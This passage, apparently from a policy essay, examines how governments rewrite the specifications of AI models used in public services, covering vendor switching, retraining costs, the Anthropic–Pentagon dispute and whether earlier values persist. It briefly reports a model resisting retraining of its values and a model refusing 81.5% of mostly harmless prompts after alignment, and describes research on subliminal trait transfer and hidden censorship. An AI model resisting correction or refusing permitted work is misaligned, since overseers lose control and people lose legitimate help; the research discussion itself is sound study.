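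The benefits agency could have the same trouble when it uses a model to sort 20,000 public comments on abolishing the housing supplement. If 3,000 of them complain about both lost income and discrimination against disabled tenants, and a new vendor's model identifies the second complaint in only a third of those, 2,000 complaints of discrimination will be missing from the minister's summary. A journalist or a court would find this harder to detect than a line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore discrimination, because the record of the change would be a new contract with a supplier's name and a price.

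Changing vendors can therefore amount to changing the specification without declaring it. This can happen by accident, when an agency takes the cheapest bid. A minister could also do it on purpose by trying several models, picking the one whose summaries suited her party, and giving price as the reason. Letting each developer keep the core of its specification does not prevent this, because the government can switch developers while every core stays the same.

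The study supports only a modest version of this argument. Carvão and colleagues used one prompt, written to imitate a policy analyst's work, and didn't test whether different wording would narrow the gaps. Their detailed comparisons cover only five policies, one for each goal. They also tested their method on 883 other documents, but they report those results for only two of the commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Both models sorted the documents much as the reference tool did, except that the three often differed on whether a document was mainly about safety or national security.

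The reference tool's scores can't be assumed correct either. Its method tends to push scores towards the middle, which may account for some of its apparent balance. This doesn't explain the differences between the commercial models, but the researchers can't say what does. Training data, product design and ordinary variation between runs could all contribute, so the specifications may have had little effect. The study also measured how models classify policy documents, which is quite different from answering a claimant.

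Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it, and how they checked its output. An agency could also run several hundred past cases through the old and new models before switching, and publish the differences. GSA's March draft would have helped, because it asked vendors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

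The same check would be useful when an agency stays with one company, since an upgrade can also change a model's behaviour. Developers revise their specifications and retire old models on their own schedule. Even if elections do not affect the core, the company could change it halfway through a government's term, and the minister might learn of the change from the assistant's answers.

### Nobody elected the developer

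When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

The benefits minister could make the same complaint. If a company's staff decide that a lawful instruction is unacceptable, voters can't remove them, and the company doesn't have to hear her case. Anthropic's position on surveillance illustrates the problem, since Congress ought to update a law that technology has made outdated. A company that fills the gap itself may choose well, but the public can't correct its mistakes.

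Defenders of the developer's role can reply that a supplier may decline terms, much as a printer may turn down a leaflet, and that the state can buy elsewhere or pay to build its own model. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance, but this did not prevent the department from carrying out surveillance without Claude. Hegseth had said that other vendors would accept his terms, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude.

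Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted more than this. He said its leaders had proposed at a December meeting that the department call them in real time to ask for exceptions to a ban, which he described as an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Even so, a general who had to telephone a supplier during an attack would have good reason to complain. A fixed list of banned uses that the buyer knows before signing is easier to defend than exceptions made at the company's discretion.

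The reply also depends on the state having a good alternative. In April 2026, while the government was still defending the designations in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Officials evidently thought the model was worth having despite the dispute. If one company's model is far ahead, or if all the leading companies adopt the same restriction, a government can avoid the restriction only by using a worse model.

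Smaller countries have even less choice. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, and British voters did not elect Anthropic's managers or the American officials who were putting pressure on them. If the American government forced a change to the core of the specification, the British assistant could change too, though the existence of Claude Gov suggests that a company might give its most demanding customer a separate version.

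The developer also has to be able to refuse a government's terms without being ruined. If the government just buys elsewhere, the developer can still offer the same core to everyone else. Hegseth went further when he barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, though Lin struck that order down. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the answer to the democratic objection also depends on developers being able to refuse without such punishment. If a developer can lose much of its other business by refusing one term, most developers will accept the term, and the executive will in practice decide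 what the core contains.

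## What a rewrite costs and how long it takes

Whoever rewrites a specification still has to apply the new text to the model. Depending on how deep the change goes, this can take from an afternoon to more than a year, and it can cost from a few hours' staff wages to tens of millions of dollars.

Companies that rent models to governments rarely publish what training them costs. The best figures come from two developers that release their models openly. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, makes Apertus. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, makes Olmo. Both report computing in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one training chip. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) price a GPU-hour at $2 in *Olmo 3*. The Swiss team gives no dollar figures, so the prices for Apertus assume the same rate.

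### Editing the prompt or the source pages

To change the benefits assistant's system prompt, an official drafts the new wording, a lawyer checks it, the team runs the old and new prompts on the same set of questions, and an engineer releases the new one. The agency's own staff can do this in a day if nobody objects. An official who rewrites a source page may not need the engineer.

The edit costs almost nothing in computing because nobody has to train anything. A longer prompt costs more to run, though, because the model reads it again before every reply and companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word). If the minister adds 500 tokens, most of a page, and the system handles 20,000 calls a day with ten replies per call, the model reads an extra 100 million tokens daily. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that costs $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year before any discount for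 repeated text.

### Fine-tuning on the new conduct

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually to change one part of its behaviour. Anyone who holds the weights can do it. An agency that rents its model has to ask the company that provides it, or use a fine-tuning service if the company sells one.

Apertus has a charter, a published statement of principles that works as its specification. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5* how they trained the smaller of their two new models to follow it. The model answered a prompt. A second model then read the answer and the charter, and wrote feedback on how to follow the charter more closely. The researchers measured how this feedback changed the probabilities the first model gave to the words of its answer, then trained it to produce the changed probabilities without seeing the feedback.

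The run used 8,354 prompts, mostly on sensitive subjects where the charter makes the most difference. It took two hours on 128 chips, or 256 GPU-hours, which would cost about $500. A new government could replace the charter with its own text and repeat the procedure.

A cheap run can still go wrong, as happened with the larger Apertus model. In early trials the charter stage seemed to damage the model's mathematics, so the team released it without that stage. They later traced the problem to inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens. Correcting the settings made the training stable, but it improved the model's score for following the charter by only 2.4%.

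### Repeating post-training

A government that wants broader changes can go back to the base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant, and repeat all of post-training. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers, then trains it to prefer the better of two answers, and finally rewards it for answers that pass a check by a program or another model. This may or may not remove the old government's values.

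The state can do this if it has the base model, the training data and engineers who know how the model was trained. If it rents the model, normally only the developer can.

Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model (parameters are the individual numbers in the weights). Ettinger and colleagues spent much of that time finding the right settings. In the imitation stage, they ran four versions side by side for 36 hours, each on 256 chips, and then spent about 12 hours evaluating and combining the results. The reward stage took about five more days, including at least one lost to technical faults. If the whole 1,024-chip cluster was reserved for all nine days, they cost about $440,000. After the first release, the team continued the reward stage for 21 days on 224 chips, which would add about $226,000.

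A single training stage can be much cheaper. The final run of preference training for the larger Apertus model took less than 12 hours on 576 chips, so it cost under $14,000.

Repeating post-training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Xu and colleagues tested their models on prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after the imitation stage and 81.5% after alignment. Most of the rise came from preference training. Some of the prompts deserved a refusal, so the final figure overstates the problem. A benefits assistant with the same fault might refuse to discuss an overdose with a claimant asking about sickness payments, and the agency would need to discover this before release.

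### Training a new model

A government might want a new model if it objected to the old model's training text or didn't trust the people who built the old model. The government's engineers would have to collect and clean the new text, train a base model on it, and then do all of the post-training.

Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to its final evaluation, including 47 days for the base model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main training run for the first Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters, took around 6 million GPU-hours, or $12 million. It estimates that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips. Both models are much less capable than the best models companies rent to governments.

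These figures leave out most of the experiments needed to find a recipe that works. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If this applied to Olmo 3, whose run cost $2.75 million, the total would be about $15 million. The Swiss figures also suggest a large gap. The logged training of the Apertus 1.5 base models from the earlier Apertus models took about 2 million GPU-hours, but the project was allocated 9 million, worth $18 million.

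The state also needs access to a large computer. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the Swiss supercomputing centre has devoted more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and other foundation models. Better designs may reduce the computing needed. Ai2 (2026) reports that a new 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo matched its predecessor on a general knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens.

### Costs outside computing

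Every change needs testing, and changes to the weights need the most because they can affect any answer. Xu and colleagues ran about 65 automated checks on each release candidate, mainly to catch technical faults such as repetitive text and broken connections to other software. They also tested by hand, because users had found that the first Apertus broke down in long conversations, a fault the standard tests had missed. None of these tests would show whether a benefits assistant explains the right of appeal correctly, so the agency has to write tests for such things itself and revise them whenever the law changes.

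The approvals come next. The US Energy Department's acquisition letter of May 2026 applies the federal rules on unbiased AI to the department's purchases. It requires an impact assessment before the department invites bids. For a high-impact system, the chief AI officer must agree in writing, lawyers must review it and the cybersecurity office must approve it, all before the department awards a contract. The system must then pass tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before it goes into use, and the contractor must check every year that it still complies.

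The letter's standard contract clause moves some of the expense to suppliers by requiring them to correct biased or repeatedly inaccurate answers "at no additional cost" to the government. This protects the agency's budget during the contract, but a supplier that expects each new government to demand corrections will probably charge more in its next bid.

Officials also need to know what has changed. If the assistant stops offering the housing supplement on Monday, the staff who take its difficult calls need new guidance that morning, or the agency will give claimants conflicting answers.

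Claims that began before the change and are still open after it are harder to handle. Suppose the housing supplement ends on June 1 for new applicants. A claimant who applied on May 28 and calls on June 3 is still entitled to it, but an assistant prompted with "the housing supplement has ended" will tell her she isn't. The prompt should include an instruction to ask when she applied, and should keep both rules until the agency has closed the last old claim. This is easy to write in a prompt but much harder to train reliably into a model's weights.

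Careful testing can cause unequal treatment. If the custodian applies a new prompt to only 2% of calls in its first week, two people with identical cases can get different advice on the same afternoon. The agency can limit the harm by testing only changes of tone or emphasis this way and applying changes in entitlement to everyone at once. It should also keep the old version, so that someone who appeals can show what the assistant would have told her. If the state holds the model, storage is cheap, because even the larger Apertus takes up only 132 gigabytes. If the agency rents the model and the company retires it, the agency may have nothing to test.

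### The timetable of Executive Order 14319

President Trump's order on "woke AI" gives a rough measure of how long a government takes to change its terms for rented models. He signed it on July 23, 2025, six months after taking office. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued his memorandum on December 11, three weeks late and 141 days after the order.

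The budget office first had to consult the heads of federal procurement policy, the General Services Administration and the White House science office. It also held listening sessions with industry on how to judge a model's transparency and risks, according to Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI*. The autumn government shutdown happened during the same period and may have added to the delay.

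Agencies then had 90 days, until March 11, 2026 (day 231), to update their procurement policies. They couldn't finish until they knew which documents the memorandum would require them to request from vendors.

The Energy Department's letter followed on May 8, day 289. By then the department had turned the two principles into a contract clause and decided which purchases it would cover. It postponed dealing with the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories, because it had not worked out how the rules should apply to scientific research.

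The letter came out on day 289, but it did not change any model that day. Contracting officers had to use the clause in new contracts immediately, but an existing contract with two years left might not include it until its next extension, on day 1,019. The letter came 473 days after the inauguration, almost a third of the way through the president's term. It remains in force until the department replaces or cancels it, so it could outlast the memorandum it applies.

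This is only one order and one department, and other agencies may have been faster. The order also had to cover every agency at once, whereas a single minister renegotiating one contract could move much faster, particularly if the company wanted to keep her business.

### Closing the assistant

A new government that dislikes an assistant can also switch it off. This requires no training data or new tests, and it can happen as quickly as the Office of Personnel Management's block on Claude in February 2026.

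The "woke AI" order also requires new contracts to make the vendor pay to decommission a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time. A government that ends the contract because it prefers another policy would have to pay for the closure itself.

Replacing the assistant is the larger expense. Suppose an official needs ten minutes for each call and an hour of staff time costs $100, including overheads. Replacing an assistant that takes 20,000 calls a day, 250 days a year, would cost about $83 million a year. At 200 calls a day, it would cost about $830,000. Closure is therefore a realistic threat to a little-used chatbot, but hardly to one that has already replaced most of an agency's telephone staff.

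### A budget for one state model

Suppose the benefits agency owns a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 and changes it either once in a four-year term or every year. The computing prices are based on the Olmo and Apertus figures. The fine-tuning estimate covers five trial runs, at $2,000 each because the model is four times the size of the smaller Apertus. The price of a new model includes the exploratory work.

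The other costs are rough guesses, with staff time again at $100 an hour. Drafting, testing, approvals and contracts take 1,000 hours for a prompt, 3,000 for fine-tuning, 5,000 for post-training and 15,000 for a new model. Engineering and data work adds no hours for a prompt, 1,000 for fine-tuning, 5,000 for post-training and 70,000 for a new model. Each type of change also requires half an hour of guidance for each of 5,000 officials, and an hour's review of each of 2,000 cases that start before the change and finish after it.

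| Cost of one change | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Repeated post-training | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Almost nothing | $10,000 | $440,000 | $15.3 million |
| Engineers and training data | None | $100,000 | $500,000 | $7 million |
| Drafting, tests, approvals and contracts | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Staff guidance | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
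| Cases that straddle the change | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total for one change in four years** | **$550,000** | **$860,000** | **$1.9 million** | **$24.3 million** |
| **Total for a change every year** | **$2.2 million** | **$3.4 million** | **$7.6 million** | **$97 million** |

The yearly totals are probably too high, because engineers could reuse tests and tools from one year to the next. But the agency would have to brief its officials and review the affected cases every time.

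Computing accounts for 63% of the cost of a new model, about 23% of the cost of repeating post-training, and 1% of the cost of fine-tuning. It is the largest cost only for a new model. Guidance and case reviews account for more than four-fifths of the cost of a prompt change. A large error in the price of chips would therefore hardly affect the cheaper options.

A government could afford to repeat post-training every year, since that would cost $1.9 million a year for an assistant doing $83 million worth of work. Time is a bigger obstacle. If each yearly change took as long as the process behind Executive Order 14319, the government would have 76 days to use the result before the next change began. Fitting in a new model would be even harder. The first Apertus came out in September 2025, and the report on its successor appeared 13 months later.

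A new government will usually start with the prompt and the source pages, which it can change in its first week. If the assistant keeps reverting to its old behavior and the government owns the weights, fine-tuning is the obvious next step. The government has little reason to train a new model unless it expects to stay in office for years or wants one for other reasons.

These budgets assume that the government does the work properly. A minister in a hurry could cut the cost from $860,000 to about $110,000 by fine-tuning the model and skipping the tests, the staff guidance and the case reviews. Much of the resulting harm would fall on claimants, through wrong advice and missed payments.

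## Whether the previous government's values survive a rewrite

Months after a new specification takes effect, the model can still give some of the answers the last government wanted. This is value persistence, the survival of dispositions from an earlier specification. These dispositions can remain in the model's weights, in training data the old model helped write, and in the thresholds and workflows officials built around its answers.

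Suppose the benefits agency owns its model, and the previous government trained it to help people claim as much as possible. The new government fine-tunes the model to put the work programme first, and it does so whenever testers ask the usual questions. But when a claimant calls in Polish about moving back in with her parents, the model lists four payments and never mentions the programme.

An agency that rents its model has less reason to worry about the weights, because the model's dispositions come from the developer unless the previous government paid for a customized version. Without customization, the previous government's influence remains mostly in the system prompt and workflows.

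### Removing Chinese state censorship from DeepSeek-R1

Nobody appears to have measured whether a state model keeps the previous government's values after an election. The closest case is an attempt to remove the Chinese government's positions from DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published R1's weights in early 2025. The model refused many questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or answered them with Communist Party positions. In mid-February, the American search company Perplexity AI released a retrained version called R1 1776.

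The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to detect them in several languages. The company used the system to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses, then retrained the model on factual answers. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, and it hasn't disclosed exactly where they came from. A new government would have the same difficulty, since whoever writes the replacement answers may bring their own politics to them.

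In its public description of R1 1776, Perplexity AI claims that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and other models as judges, and reported that its mathematics and reasoning had not declined.

Outside testers found more of the old model left. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried the free version in early March. In English, it handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than the original, but its Chinese answers were largely unaltered. In Chinese it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. The test was informal, and the group published examples rather than a score.

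Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched more systematically. Their program supplies the opening words of a model's reasoning, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. It then generates six requests about each new topic and counts the topic as refused if the model declines at least half of them. The program starts another search from each topic it finds.

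They ran this on a full-precision copy and a compressed copy of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, and the full-precision copy refused none. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision copy during development but was running the compressed one in its commercial service. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

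Rounding may explain the difference. If retraining moves a weight from 0.5012 to 0.5031 and compression rounds it to the nearest hundredth, both values become 0.50 and the change is lost. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their result means that a government can approve one version of a model and deploy a less thoroughly rewritten one.

China Media Project ran its tests before the fix, so it may have been using the compressed model. But that wouldn't easily explain the gap between languages, because Rager and colleagues saw the old behaviour return in English as well as Chinese. Rager and colleagues were also looking for refusals, while China Media Project's examples were full answers that repeated the official line. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a Reporters Without Borders report on Chinese chatbots, found that DeepSeek refused most often but did so openly.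 Alibaba's Qwen would score better on a test that counts refusals, but it gave longer answers and described the detention camps in Xinjiang as "education and vocational training centres".

Other researchers have removed R1's censorship by editing or compressing the weights most closely associated with it. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), they reported that the model then answered sensitive questions and kept most of its performance. The paper concludes that the censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask" nor "an immutable essence".

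The layer at which a model is restricted matters to anyone who inherits a copy. A filter on the developer's servers affects only people who use those servers, whereas a restriction in the weights is copied with them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Their experiments on ten models could not separate the layers, but Chinese-developed models refused otherwise identical political requests more often when the requests concerned China, even among models with published weights.

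### Drift back towards earlier training

A rewrite that works at first might wear off as engineers keep updating the model. The best-known evidence is from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which argues that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge body of text.

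They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier copy was easier in all 27 comparisons, judged by the model's error in predicting the text it was imitating. With the smallest Llama on a set of general instructions, the error was 0.16 going back and 0.20 going forward. Some other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

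In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretrained state. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

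This predicts that the new government's values may fade, but not that the previous government's will return. If both governments set their values in post-training, a drifting model would move towards the base model that both started from. The previous government's values would return only if they were in the pretraining text, which is possible after a party has spent ten years filling official websites with its own account of its policies.

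Liu and colleagues cite research showing that state-controlled media appears in training data and can make a model's answers more favourable to the leaders that the media promotes. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use for training. It adds that the finding doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

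Ji and colleagues used small, older models, and in the experiment on safe answers they deliberately trained the models to give unsafe ones. They did not show that routine updates would have the same effect. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on their account and argues that the examples furthest from a model's existing answers do most to pull it back toward how it behaved before safety training. An agency could leave such examples out of its updates, but just after a policy change, those may be the examples that teach the new policy.

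Researchers have also seen a model resist attempts to retrain its values, so a new government can't assume that a model that behaves well during training will continue to do so afterwards.

### Training data that the old model helped to write

Developers often use one model to write or grade the training material for another, as the Apertus team did. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on fine-tuning data from its predecessor, V3, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The benefits agency might similarly buy a new base model and train it on the old assistant's 100,000 best-rated calls. Along with good phone manners, the new assistant would learn the old order of payments.

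Rager and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.3 answered requests on all the China-sensitive subjects they list. After DeepSeek trained the same model to reason like R1, the resulting version refused requests on every one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) states that R1's censorship transfers to models trained on its output. China Media Project found an American example in Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which recommended an open mind about Taiwan and then asserted that the island was Chinese territory.

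An agency can look for this kind of transfer by searching the training data for refusals, slogans and the old order of payments. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a kind that such a search would miss, called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then used the numbers to train a "student", a copy of the model from before it was given the trait. The student then tended to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

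van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and added politicians. They trained each student on 10,000 examples. One version of Qwen learned from the numbers of a teacher that had instructions to love Donald Trump, and it named him in about 78% of its answers. A comparison student, trained on numbers from a model without those instructions, named him in about 0.06%. Inspecting the data would probably not have helped, because a simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But the effect varied widely between models, and the French model Ministral hardly changed at all.

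Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how much this matters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model, trained to prefer wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen.

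The newer positive results, from Van der Weijden and colleagues and from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), don't answer this objection because they also used LoRA. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* found hidden traits passing through eight further kinds of training task, but the results were erratic. When the task was summarizing text, a preference for whales passed at close to 100% and a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all.

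The base model also matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined the internal patterns associated with ten traits. A pattern from one Olmo 3 model helped predict its sibling's trait-influenced output, but the method failed between unrelated model families.

A new government could therefore avoid most of the hidden transfer by training all the weights, rewriting the system prompt or starting from another company's base model. An agency that saves money by using LoRA on the old base and keeps the old prompt faces the greatest risk of it. Ordinary copying is the larger risk overall, because it needs no special conditions and affected even models whose makers had good reason to avoid it.

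### Thresholds and workflows

Some of the old government's choices lie outside the model, in decisions such as how many staff to hire. Suppose the benefits model gives each new claim a risk score from 0 to 1, and the last government had officials review any claim that scored 0.7 or more. That sent 5% of 20,000 claims a month to review, so the agency hired enough reviewers for 1,000. The new government retrains the model, and 3,000 claims a month now score above 0.7. The reviewers can't handle that many, so a manager raises the threshold until only 1,000 claims need review. The last government's balance between catching fraud and paying people quickly still constrains the retrained model, though no minister decided to keep it.

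Tests can also preserve the previous government's values. Before releasing a new version, engineers usually compare its answers with a set that officials have approved. If the officials approved those answers under the old government, an assistant that puts the work programme first will fail, and the engineers may treat this as a fault and restore the old order. Letters, staff scripts and other agencies' software may also depend on the old answers.

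The previous government's values can also persist in thresholds, templates and approved answers that depend on the model. There seem to be no experiments on this comparable to those on weights, but explaining it requires no unusual theory of how models learn. It affects rented models as much as state-built ones, and expanded use of AI is hard to reverse in any case. The practical remedy is to list every such threshold, template and answer, with the date it was set and who set it, and have the new minister confirm or change the important ones.

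### Why some answers change and others don't

Modest fine-tuning can change a model's political answers a great deal. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples that contained no politics made Qwen name Trump. Qwen had refused to name a favourite politician in 20% to 25% of cases, and training on politicians' numbers made it refuse less often. Perplexity's 40,000 prompts visibly changed the English answers of a model with 671 billion parameters.

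These results are compatible with the earlier values persisting, because training most affects answers to questions like those in the training data. Perplexity's customers probably asked about Taiwan mainly in English, and the English answers improved most. The model may still give the old answer to a question in another language or one that involves unfamiliar facts. A compressed copy of the model may also give the old answers.

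The strength of a claim can matter too. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probability a model gives to a true statement with the probabilities it gives to false ones. An 8-billion-parameter model gave a much higher probability to the true statement that the Chinese government had sent troops against protesters in Tiananmen Square than to the false alternatives. But when the true statement was that China censors discussion of the massacre, the model gave a false alternative the higher probability, by almost as wide a margin. The two items test different facts, so wording alone may not explain the gap. But an official who had asked only about the troops would have concluded that the model was accurate on Tiananmen.

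Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model often ended its reasoning as soon as it had begun, then refused to answer. When the researchers supplied the opening words "I know that", it described the protests. The model already contained the information but tended not to use it. Retraining can remove that tendency for thousands of questions and leave it unchanged for others.

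Changing one-word answers is also easier than changing conduct. A model that names a different politician won't necessarily explain a benefit cut differently. Training on animal lovers' numbers also reduced Qwen's rate of valid answers to the animal question from 99% to about half.

### How a new government could check

People who haven't seen the training questions should write the test questions, and the testers should use the exact version that will go into service, with its compression and system prompt. The questions should cover every language that claimants use. China Media Project (2025) describes a study by SpeechMap.ai that put 50 China-sensitive questions to Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. The study sorted the answers into complete, evasive and denied. Evasions should be counted separately because Liu and colleagues found that models that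 refuse in one language may change the subject in another.

Liu and colleagues also changed only the place each request concerned: China, a foreign democracy or somewhere fictional. The benefits agency could ask the assistant to explain three payments with identical rules, one created by the old government, one by the new government and one invented. If the assistant is consistently warmer about the old government's payment, the rewrite hasn't removed all of its favouritism towards that government.

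Values left over from the previous government don't always look partisan. The Chinese-developed models resisted requests to organize people even in support of the government. A tester who looked only for hostility to the new ministers would miss a disposition like that.

The number of test questions limits how low a failure rate testers can establish. Suppose they draw 300 questions at random from real queries, and the assistant gives the old government's answer to none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At ten million queries a month, the assistant could still give the old government's answer up to about 100,000 times a month.

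| Independent questions, no failures | Highest likely failure rate | Possible failures in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The true failure rate could be far lower, even zero. When testers find no failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions. If they find one failure in 300 questions, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If they find none but their graders miss a fifth of all failures, the limit is about 1.2%.

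The calculation also assumes that the questions resemble real calls and are independent, which 300 rewordings of one question would not be. A random sample may include few people from a small group. If 2% of callers speak Polish, about six of the 300 questions will be in Polish. Even if all six answers are clean, the failure rate among Polish speakers could be as high as 39%, or 79,000 wrong answers a month. To get the 1% limit for each language, the agency needs 300 questions in each.

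Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, so testers should also search for them directly. Rager and colleagues tested their search program on Tulu 3, a model whose training data is public. The program found more than 80% of the topics that the developers had trained the model to refuse. Asking the model for a list worked almost as well on Tulu 3, but failed to uncover the China-sensitive topics in DeepSeek's model. The program works only if testers can write the opening of the model's response, which most commercial services didn't allow when the paper came out.

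A state that holds the weights can also compare the internals of the old and new models, which can point testers to subjects they hadn't thought of. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models from different developers this way and found an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers then used 30 prompts to measure how the feature affected the models' answers.

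Before blaming the old government for a retrained model's wrong answer, the agency should put the same question to the old model and to another model that never had the old specification. If all three get a housing rule wrong, the cause is probably a confusing source page. If only the old and retrained models make the error, it is more likely that the old government's values have persisted.

### When persistence is wanted

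Some of the assistant's dispositions ought to survive every election. If a court orders the agency to keep paying the housing supplement while the court hears a challenge to its abolition, the assistant should tell claimants about the order under any minister. It should also always tell people about their right of appeal. Voters can change the law that a court applies, but electing a new government doesn't cancel the court's orders.

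The general disposition to respect court orders belongs in the specification and the training, where a minister can't remove it just by editing the system prompt. A particular order belongs on the source pages, because a higher court may overturn it. If an agency trained the order into the weights, it could keep influencing the model after being overturned, and somebody would have another leftover to find.

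Training protects such safeguards less than their supporters might hope. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred unsafe examples undid much of the effect of thousands of safe ones. A government that holds the weights could remove respect for court orders in the same way, while an accidental preference for the old order of payments survived in Polish. The court, legislature or custodian responsible for the safeguards therefore needs to test for them after each retraining, with as many questions as the minister uses to look for traces of the old specification.

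Critics of the bureaucracy worry about the opposite problem. In September 2026 a Washington Examiner headline claimed that AI is making the federal bureaucracy "unfireable". The article agrees with President Trump that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and warns that agencies are automating it faster than most people realize. The Department of Veterans Affairs reports 215 high-impact uses of AI, and the Justice Department reports 114.

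The complaint is stronger when it is about workflows than when it is about the model itself, which a government can switch off in a day and which has no union or right of appeal. If the assistant is too expensive to shut down, the new minister has to work with the thresholds and approved answers she inherited. A risk threshold can obstruct her as much as a manager she could publicly dismiss, but it may have no owner, and she may not know it exists.

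The opposite fear is that AI removes the friction that officials provide. *AI and Civil Service Purges*, published on Schneier on Security, calls this friction "ballast". Both fears can be justified in the same agency, since a minister may be able to rewrite the system prompt within hours and still be running her predecessor's fraud policy a year later.

A disposition that the AI inherits from the previous government's specification is easiest to defend when it is in a published text that the new government can read, challenge and, if it has the legal power, repeal. Respect for court orders can meet that standard. If a habit survives without anyone choosing to keep it, neither the minister nor the public knows there is anything to dispute, so it fails the standard even if it happens to help claimants.

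## How fast and how far rewrites for political ends have gone

On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to be a single entrance to federal services. Within hours it contradicted the president about the 2020 election and then stopped discussing the subject. The episode shows how fast a state model's answers can change and how little outsiders may learn about why. It can't show what new leaders do with a model they inherit, because there had been no change of government.

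### America.gov's first two days

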